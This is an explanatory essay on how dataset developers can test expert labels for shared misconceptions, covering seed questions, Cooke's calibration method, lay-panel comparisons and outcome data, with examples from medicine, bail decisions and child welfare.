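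Developers can check experts' credentials, measure how well the experts agree, or count how often they are right on questions with known answers. Only the last test can expose an error that everyone on the panel shares.

### Credentials

In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers whose titles included a term such as "domain expert" or "non-expert". Of these, 51 did not explicitly define the experts or non-experts they used, and for 29, Díaz and Smith could not infer a definition either. The other papers mostly relied on education, job or work experience. In one, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The review has no category for defining expertise by measured accuracy. Because the search covered only titles, the proportions may not hold for machine learning as a whole.

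Some developers screen their experts much more strictly. *Xpertbench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, required every expert to have at least three years of practical experience. The panel held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Candidates also had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task, which at least one senior annotator reviewed.

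These rules probably keep out people who know too little, but they seem less likely to keep out people who share a misconception. A licence shows that someone has learned what the profession teaches, and the manuals for the Draw-a-Person test taught signs that researchers had tested and failed to confirm. If whoever wrote an exam believes that liars look away, a detective who gives that answer will be marked correct. A senior detective with the same belief would approve the detective's trial labels.

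### Agreement

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. The paper estimated that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% that neither explained.

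The 2.4% suggests that few physicians are much harsher or more lenient than their colleagues. But both figures come from comparing physicians with one another, so neither shows how often they are all wrong. If all the physicians wrongly passed the same kind of answer, their pass rates would rise together without differing any more than before, and they would agree on every one of those cases.

Agreement among experts does not show that a question has a settled answer. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the health question was ambiguous or lacked information. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. They may have agreed that a good answer would admit what medicine does not know, but a reader could not tell the last two groups apart by their agreement rates alone.

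### Five AI tools in one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months observing how managers at a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools for radiology. All five had high reported scores. The tool for estimating the age of a child's bones, for example, scored 0.989, where 1 meant perfect agreement with radiologists. All five disappointed when the hospital tried them. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it".

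The managers then looked at how people had produced the labels and found that the radiologists who read scans for the study of the mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier images. Ignoring those images in practice would be malpractice. The managers also realized that they had no good measure of radiologists' accuracy.

This is good evidence that radiologists vary and that labels can leave out much of what experts do in practice. It is weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong, because the hospital tested the tools mainly against its own radiologists. A poor result could mean that the developer's or the hospital's labels were wrong, or that the tool did not suit the hospital's patients.

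The developers of the two breast cancer tools had used biopsies or follow-up records, which are better references than a radiologist's opinion, but the hospital relied on one radiologist's opinion for most cases. The manager who reviewed the mammogram results said that both the model and the radiologist were often wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about beliefs that all radiologists share. The hospital went ahead with three of the tools anyway, partly because managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was "horrible".

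### Asking other experts to check the answers

A developer can also ask new experts to check the labels, and they can find many mistakes. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which specialists in condensed matter theory had written. The reviewers repaired 29 of the 30 faulty CMT-Benchmark questions, often by adding a missing assumption.

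Reviewers make mistakes too. Across four of the benchmarks, two physicists classified the same 196 questions and disagreed about 56, so a third physicist decided those. For CMT-Benchmark, reviewers outlined their own approach before they read the reference solution, which should have made them less likely to accept it uncritically.

One faulty reference answer looks more like a misconception than a slip. The question asked whether a weight on a spring could ever return to its resting point sooner with less resistance than critical damping, which is the amount that lets it settle fastest without overshooting. The reference answer was no. The correct answer is yes, because with less resistance the weight may pass through the resting point earlier, then overshoot and swing back. The question's author may have remembered critical damping simply as "the fastest".

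The reviewer could correct this because the answer follows from the equations, whatever other physicists believe. New detectives who checked the ten detectives' labels would have no similar way to work out the right answer. If they also believed that liars look away, they would approve all 500 wrong labels.

A developer's choice of which answers to check also matters. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam checked only the questions that one model appeared to get wrong, so they would have missed any question where the model and the answer key had the same wrong answer.

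*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to choose questions for review. Models that do well on one question in a benchmark usually do well on the others, so the researchers looked for questions that broke this pattern. They gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws. One flawed answer, in a set of clinical questions, was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, but it actually rises.

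The method can catch a misconception if the better models answer correctly, because the expert's wrong label will then make them score unusually badly on that question. But if the better models have learned the misconception more thoroughly from the same textbooks, the question will probably look normal. Truong and colleagues warn that similar training can hide flaws, and recommend using models from at least ten organizations.

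### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often right.

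Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests came back positive, and later found out whether they were right. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Detectives seem to fail the second, because although contradictions in a story are a valid sign of lying, a detective rarely learns for certain who lied.

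Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt their tongues to confirm his hunches and did not wash his hands.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of check. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt confident when he assessed new candidates.

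Experts who are good at one part of their job may be bad at another, as when an auditor who judges unpaid invoices well misses signs of fraud. Developers can use the two conditions to decide which experts are worth testing, but these show only whether experts could have learned the task. To find out whether they did, developers need to test them on questions with known answers.

### Cooke's method

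People usually consult experts because they lack data, which makes the experts' answers hard to check. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a method that addresses this problem. Roger Cooke developed it in the 1980s to estimate uncertain quantities. Experts answer the questions of interest along with *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this "treating experts as statistical hypotheses".

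For each question, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. If she is right about her own uncertainty, then in a set of 20 seed questions, about 1 true value should fall below her first number, about 9 between the first and second, about 9 between the second and third, and about 1 above the third.

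Her *calibration score* shows how well the results fit this pattern. As Aspinall (2013) explains in a lecture on the method, it tests the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated. The analyst calculates

D = 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true values that fell in interval *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share that should have done (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a very poor one.

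An expert could be well calibrated but useless if her ranges were enormous, so she also gets an *information score*, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is

I = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is the share of all plausible answers that lies in interval *i*. If the answer could be anything from 0 to 100, an expert who says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages this over the questions, multiplies it by the calibration score, and gives each expert a weight in proportion to the result.

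The table shows three invented experts with 20 seed questions each.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval, lowest to highest | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 5, 13, 2, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.0002 |
| Weight | 56% | 44% | 0.02% |

Expert C's estimates were too high on 18 of the 20 questions, as a doctor's might be if she overestimated how common diseases are. The method gives C almost no weight, even though her ranges were as narrow as A's.

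If all three experts overestimated like C, their calibration scores would all be near 0. The weights would not show this, because they always add up to 100%. A developer who wants to detect shared errors therefore needs to look at the calibration scores before turning them into weights.

The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, therefore recommend seeds from the same subject and in the same format as the real questions. The best seeds are about figures that nobody has yet but that an official report will soon publish. They also note that equal weights often work well for a single best estimate, and that performance weights help more with describing uncertainty.

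Most expert labels are categories such as "lying" or "truthful", so the developer can count how many seeds each expert gets right. If the experts give probabilities, the developer can use the Brier score instead.

### A procedure for a labelled dataset

The procedure below is an inference from the studies in this and earlier sections, none of which tested it as a whole.

1. Write some seed questions on which a suspected misconception would give the wrong answer, and choose others at random from the kind of items in the dataset. Mix both with the ordinary work, so that experts do not know which answers the developer will check.
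2. Give the same seed questions to a panel of laypeople.
3. Show some items twice, with an irrelevant detail changed, and show others twice with no change.
4. Record beside each reference answer how anyone knows it.

The first step matters because random seeds can easily include no cases that reveal a narrow misconception. A doctor who ignores base rates goes badly wrong mainly when a disease is rare and the test is positive. Suppose such cases make up 5% of a dataset. The chance that 20 random seeds include none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that they include three or more, which might be enough to show a pattern, is about 8%. The developer would need 59 random seeds to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

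If the developer instead writes 20 seeds about positive tests for rare diseases, a doctor who ignores base rates will get nearly all of them wrong. The developer can calculate the correct answers with Bayes' theorem, without relying on another doctor.

The developer should report the two kinds of seed separately. Suppose the doctor labels 10% of the affected cases correctly and 96% of the rest, or about 92% of the whole dataset. If the developer averaged her results on 20 aimed seeds and 20 random ones, she would seem to be right only about half the time.

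Developers can aim seeds at a misconception only if they already suspect it. They can look for candidates in surveys of popular beliefs, textbook claims that later research has overturned, and mistakes that students often make. Random seeds can still uncover misconceptions that nobody suspected, as long as these affect many items. For example, the ten detectives were wrong about half their clips, so 20 random seeds would make the problem obvious.

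### What a lay panel adds

Seed questions show how often experts are wrong, and having a lay panel answer the same questions helps show why. The developer needs to compare the two groups question by question, because the forecasting studies showed that experts and the public can have the same average score while making different errors.

A developer might give experts and laypeople 100 seed questions with four options each. Say most experts choose a wrong answer on 20 of them, and most laypeople on 40. If the two groups' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 8 questions. If both are wrong on 18, those questions may just be hard, so the developer should also check which wrong answers people chose. With three wrong options to choose from, two groups who were guessing would pick the same one on about 6 of the 18. If they pick the same one on 16, they probably share a misconception,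 or the developer's own answer is wrong.

The developer can then search the rest of the dataset for items where experts gave the answer that the misconception predicts, and pay to find out the correct answers to those.

A lay panel cannot identify errors that come from professional training. The graduate students who had taken a course on a personality questionnaire saw more false relationships in it than undergraduates did. If experts are wrong and laypeople are right, the developer should suspect the experts' training.

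### Irrelevant details and a record of sources

The repeated items in the third step measure how easily irrelevant information, such as a case number, influences the experts. Some items must be repeated unchanged because experts often contradict themselves even when they see the same item twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If 10% of labels change when the item is identical and 25% change when the case number is different, the case number probably accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points.

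The record in the fourth step needs only a short note beside each answer stating its basis, such as "researcher told the speaker to lie", "follows from Bayes' theorem", "biopsy" or "two of three radiologists". With such notes, the hospital managers would not have had to search research papers and regulatory filings to learn that one tool's labels came from biopsies and another's from the average opinion of three radiologists. The developer could also report a model's accuracy separately for each basis. If a model scored 95% against radiologists' opinions and 80% against biopsies, the gap would suggest that it had learned some of the radiologists' errors, although patients who have biopsies may also be harder to diagnose.

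### Whether GPQA's filter removes shared misconceptions

GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions, removes questions that non-experts answer correctly, so that those left require expertise. An answer counts as correct if it matches the experts' answer key. If the key contains a misconception that the public shares, non-experts will tend to choose the keyed answer, and this filtering will tend to remove the question. This is an inference from how the filter works, and the size of the effect in GPQA is unknown.

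Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a popular misconception marked as the correct answer. A filter removes any question on which at least two of three non-experts choose the marked answer. Each non-expert has a 30% chance of choosing it on an ordinary question and a 70% chance on a faulty one. The filter removes about 205 of the 950 ordinary questions and 39 of the 50 faulty ones, which reduces the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 1.4%.

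It would instead raise the share of questions with errors that only experts make. If non-experts had a 10% chance of choosing the key's wrong answer, about 49 of those 50 questions would survive, and their share would rise to about 6%. A layperson who knew the right answer would be marked wrong, which would help keep the question in.

A filtered benchmark may therefore have fewer errors in its answer key but be less suitable for studying shared misconceptions, because the filter has removed many of the questions on which experts and laypeople make the same mistake. This also limits what oversight experiments that use GPQA can show about such mistakes. A developer who wanted to find misconceptions could start by checking the removed questions. In the example, 16% of them have a misconception in the key, compared with 5% of the original drafts.

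## What outcome data measure and how they mislead

A developer can use an *outcome label*, which is a reference answer taken from outcome data, instead of relying on experts. Outcome labels can be wrong too, but outcomes can expose mistakes that experts share. For example, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found in *Diagnosing Physician Error* that doctors test some patients for heart attacks too readily and others too rarely.

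Suppose the police force stops using the ten detectives' labels and instead records whether each speaker confessed within a month. Some liars never confess, and some honest people confess falsely. The detectives also choose to question people who looked away again, so most confessions come from those people. A model trained on confessions could learn the gaze rule even though the data contain none of the detectives' opinions.

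Even a perfect record of what happened does not show what anyone could have foreseen. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) gives approximate figures for Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65. About 5% of members die in a year, but a statistical model gave only 1% of members a risk of death above 50%. Among 100,000 members, about 510 of the 1,000 at high risk would die, as would about 4,455 of the other 99,000. A doctor who predicted survival whenever it was more likely than death would miss about 90% of the deaths, even if she judged every patient's risk as well as the model did.

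### Health costs in place of health needs

Sometimes the record is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Its makers trained it on insurance records, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Cost was a *proxy* for need, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. The program automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%.

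The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more chronic conditions, higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient might therefore get a lower score than an equally ill white patient. The study suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including trouble getting to a clinic, less trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

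Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer program by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A developer who checked the algorithm only against recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they also had records of patients' health. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. This label reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

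### Illness and crime that nobody recorded

The improved label still depends on medical records, and a chronic condition usually enters those records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure patients' characteristics and outcomes imperfectly. They argue that a model trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

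Suppose two towns each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed 80 of the diabetics in the first town but only 40 in the second, where people see a doctor less often. A model trained on diagnoses would predict that diabetes is twice as common in the first town. A health service that used the model to decide where to offer tests would move tests from the second town to the first. The next set of records might show 90 diagnoses in the first town and 30 in the second, which would seem to confirm the model's predictions.

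The same problem arises with heart attacks. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan point out that doctors never test the vast majority of emergency patients for one. An untested patient may be healthy or may have had a heart attack that nobody noticed. If the developer counts all these patients as healthy, the model partly learns which patients doctors suspect of having a heart attack. If doctors believed that every heart attack causes chest pain, they would rarely test patients without it, so the outcome data would contain few heart attacks that contradicted the belief.

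Records of crime have similar gaps. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses convictions instead of arrests to measure reoffending, because police sometimes arrest innocent people. People with a new conviction almost certainly did reoffend, but convictions miss crimes that nobody detected or that were never successfully prosecuted. Neither arrests nor convictions measure reoffending itself, so a developer has to decide whether counting innocent people or missing real crimes would do less harm.

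### Bail and selective labels

In some fields, an expert's decision determines whether an outcome can happen. A US judge, for example, decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can commit another crime in the community. Researchers call the resulting data *selective labels*, because outcomes exist only for cases in which the expert made a particular decision.

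Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge sees that 50 of them are drunk and jails those 50, of whom 20 would have reoffended if released. The judge releases the other 50, and 5 of them reoffend. A model trained only on the files and the outcomes of the released defendants will give all 100 a 10% risk, although the true average is 25%.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this problem partly by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The comparison works like this, with invented numbers:

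1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 reoffend.
2. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 14 of the 80 reoffend.
3. From the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released, the algorithm picks the 10 it considers most dangerous. Records show that 8 of those 10 reoffended.
4. If the lenient judges had also jailed those 10, they would have released 80 defendants, of whom 10 reoffended.

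The algorithm would therefore have jailed as many people as the strict judges, with 10 reoffenders instead of 14. The researcher knows every outcome in this comparison because the algorithm chose only among people whom the lenient judges had released.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These estimates are less certain than the comparison above, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Judges may also care more about violent crime or racial inequality than about crime overall. But every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve this while reducing racial disparities.

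Near-random assignment can also improve the algorithms. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used it in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes, which made their algorithms predict misconduct more accurately.

These methods need judges to disagree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that the usual statistical corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of a recorded outcome. If every judge wrongly believed that defendants with a certain tattoo always flee, and jailed all of them, no bail record could show the mistake. Outcome data are therefore least able to correct an error that all the experts share and act on.

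### Predictions that change the outcome

An expert's warning can look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The social worker's visit may make the child safer.

Suppose call workers send a social worker to 100 homes. Without a visit, 40 of the children would come to harm, but the visits protect 30 of them, so the records show harm to 10. The call workers screen out another 100 reports, and 10 of those children come to harm. The call workers correctly identified the group with four times the risk, but the records show the same rate of harm in both groups. A model trained on these outcomes would learn to ignore whatever worried the call workers. To measure the original risk directly, the agency would have to leave some of the worrying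 reports uninvestigated, which would be hard to justify.

A prediction that would otherwise have been false can also come true because experts act on it. If doctors expect that a patient in a coma will not recover, they may withdraw treatment, and the patient is then more likely to die. If doctors all wrongly believed that a certain sign ruled out recovery, they could withdraw treatment from every patient who had it, and accurate records of the resulting deaths would seem to prove them right.

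### What a mammography trial found early and late

Developers also have to decide how long to wait for outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them detect cancer.

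ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that interim analyses found 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected with AI. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good.

The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This 12% difference, about 82 women against 93, was not statistically significant. The trial does provide good evidence that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse,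 which is what the researchers designed it to test.

Another result looks more impressive. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and this difference was statistically significant. But these percentages combine the early and late outcomes:

share detected = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the group without AI, screening would still have found 338 of its 431 cancers, or 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the trial has not yet shown how many of those would have caused harm.

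Many of these cancers may have been dangerous ones that would have appeared after the two years. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics. Data on deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence but take much longer to collect. Even the results on interval cancers were published almost five years after the first women joined the trial, and developers may have replaced the AI system by then.

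### Using experts' decisions where they agree

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a good example of why experts should sometimes be trusted over outcomes. The county receives about 15,000 calls a year and gives its call workers a risk score, which is a predictive model's estimate of the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home. The county chose this outcome because removal is serious and depends less than other outcomes on the habits of individual staff. But many children at risk can stay at home if their family gets help. An agency that followed the model too closely might neglect these children and mostly investigate families it would later separate.

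De-Arteaga and colleagues wanted to train a model on the call workers' decisions where the workers agreed, and on removals elsewhere. They could not measure agreement directly, because only one worker had handled each call. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict, from the county's records, whether a call worker will send a case for investigation.
2. Find the cases in which this model is at least 95% sure of the decision, either way.
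3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. Discard cases in which the prediction depends too heavily on a few workers, who might simply have handled all the calls of that kind.
4. Use the workers' decision as the label for the remaining cases and the recorded outcome for all others, then train a new model on these combined labels.

They tested the method on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county used any risk model. They checked whether the combined labels captured more kinds of risk by using two outcomes that none of the models was trained on: whether the social worker found the report justified, and whether the family was offered services.

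The model trained only on removals prioritized these cases poorly. A model trained only on the workers' decisions did much better on them but was much worse at predicting removals. The model trained on combined labels predicted removals about as well as the removals model and did considerably better on both new outcomes.

This is good evidence that the call workers noticed risks that removal does not capture, but weaker evidence that they were right about them. A social worker's finding and an offer of services are also professional judgements, so if call workers and social workers shared a stereotype about certain families, the two new outcomes could make the call workers look more accurate than they were. These outcomes also exist only for calls the workers chose to investigate.

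### When all the experts share a bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested their method in simulations, where they could define the correct answers. They used real records of emergency patients and simulated 20 experts deciding which patients needed priority. Hospital admission was the outcome label, but the simulation also counted some patients as needing priority because they were over 65 or in severe pain.

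The table shows how often each model would rank a patient who needed priority above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes | Model trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about one group of patients, very accurate about the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them reject all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
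| All of them reject all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The combined labels helped even when many experts were biased, because the experts' decisions about women were not predictable enough to pass the 95% threshold. When every expert rejected every woman, the decisions became perfectly predictable, and the method treated this bias as expert knowledge.

Outcomes could mislead too. In another version of the simulation, the outcome was known only for patients whom the experts had accepted, so there were no outcomes for women. The model trained on outcomes fell to 0.695, which was still better than the 0.594 for the model trained on combined labels.

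De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if adding the experts' decisions sharply changes how often the model selects people from different groups. The gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points when all the experts rejected all women, and by 10 to 21 points in the milder cases. But a large change can also mean that the experts are correcting a bad proxy, as they might if they knew that Black patients were sicker than their costs suggested. The check also works only for groups that the developer thinks to compare.

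Observed data alone cannot show whether experts agree because they are right. Suppose call workers always send a social worker to families with a history of drug use, but the authorities rarely remove those children. The workers may have recognized a real risk that doesn't require removal, or they may share a prejudice, and the records would look the same either way. De-Arteaga and colleagues advise developers to use knowledge of the field to decide whether to trust the agreement, but the people with that knowledge are often the same experts whose beliefs are in doubt.

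## When outcome data should override expert consensus

Outcome data can mislead, but sometimes they are good enough to overrule experts. Three examples from medicine show what this takes.

### Which patients to test for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked US hospital. Doctors tested 2.9% of the patients for a blocked heart artery, and about one test in seven led to treatment. The researchers trained a model on the test results and used it to predict risk for patients outside the training data.

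The doctors' decisions to test were fairly easy to check because every test had a result. Among the 20% of tested patients whom the model rated lowest-risk, the tests found so few blockages that each year of life saved cost about $1.35 million.

The untested patients were harder to judge. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group, but they had information that the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked and the patient's ECG, a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs to the model for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors' extra information was therefore relevant, and Obermeyer warns in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics* against treating the algorithm as the "arbiter of truth".

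The researchers instead looked at what happened to the untested patients afterwards. Within 30 days, 15.6% of those in the highest-risk group had died or had serious heart trouble, such as a dangerous heart rhythm. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk reaches 2%. If the doctors had been right that these patients were safe, few of them would have had heart trouble so soon.

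The doctors had probably overlooked the risk. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% went on to have one of these events. If the doctors had recognized the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

The researchers also compared patients who arrived at similar hours and on the same days of the week but were seen by different shifts of staff, some of which tested more patients than others. Arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to the health of patients as a whole, but it reduced deaths among high-risk patients over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. If the high-testing shifts had simply given better care, low-risk patients should have benefited too.

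The doctors seem to have relied too much on obvious symptoms. They were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient with chest pain than another patient with the same predicted risk. They also overrated shortness of breath and gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs. Chest pain is a real sign of a blockage, so the doctors were right to consider it but gave it too much weight. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the doctors may have noticed something else about the patients with chest pain.

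### What radiologists missed in knee X-rays

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade for arthritis. One possible explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the grades, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, miss some of the damage.

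In 2021 researchers tested these explanations with X-rays from 4,172 patients who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a model to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, then tested it on patients who were not in the training data. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from radiologists, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the model, it fell to 6.1 points, a reduction of 43%.

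The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of pain that the grades leave out. The model also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, which suggests that its advantage did not come only from detecting patients' race in the images. However, it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it used.

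Another study of X-rays from the same national collection gives a reason for caution. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models that, according to Dartmouth Health, could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, neither of which is visible in a knee. Models can evidently find patterns in these images that have nothing to do with disease. The pain researchers checked for several such patterns, including differences between the clinics that took the X-rays, but could not rule out all of them.

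### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and increased deaths

Heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave these patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed obvious that this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by randomly giving patients either a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment was already working as the doctors intended. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that the interim results surprised the trial's safety board and led the investigators to stop giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final totals for these two drugs after an average of ten months, and the trial's report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression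 Trial* (1991), divides the deaths by cause.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths were the kind doctors had hoped to prevent. Manufacturers estimated that over 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the results became public.

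### Whether the public shared these errors

None of these studies shows that experts shared a false belief with the public. The heart attack study comes closest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe chest pain as the stereotypical heart attack symptom in both textbooks and the public's understanding, but they did not test whether laypeople overrate it. Most laypeople have no opinion about how to grade an X-ray, and the theory behind the heart drugs came from cardiology.

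The studies are still useful here, because a developer choosing between outcomes and expert labels faces the same problem whatever caused the experts' error. Lay beliefs affect only how much the experts' agreement counts as evidence. For example, clinicians' agreement about the signs in drawings counted for less because untrained students saw the same signs.

### The argument for overriding the experts

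A developer has a strong case for preferring outcomes to expert labels when five things are true:

1. The outcome measures what the label is about.
2. Researchers can see the outcome whatever the expert decided.
3. The result is not noise.
4. The experts' errors are correlated, or the experts lacked the feedback to learn the right answer.
5. The question is one of fact.

A sound measurement of the right outcome should then outweigh the experts' agreement. But someone defending the experts could challenge any of the five.

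**Does the outcome measure the right thing?** Almost every recorded outcome is a proxy to some extent. The heart drugs reduced extra heartbeats, so they looked successful by that measure, and a model trained on it would have learned to recommend them. Deaths were a better measure because the treatment was meant to prevent them.

The knee study is a less clear case. Radiologists grade the visible damage to the joint, and a grade can be correct without predicting pain. Patients' reports should override the grades if a developer wants to know how much a knee hurts, but not if the developer wants to know how far the bone has worn away.

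Researchers often can't see the outcome in every case, a problem known as selective labels. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had no test results for untested patients, and knew about their later heart trouble only if they returned to the same health system. Data on deaths were more complete because they came from national records. A gap in the data is less worrying when it works against the researchers' conclusion, as this one probably did. Some untested patients may have had heart attacks that another hospital treated, which would make the doctors look better than they were.

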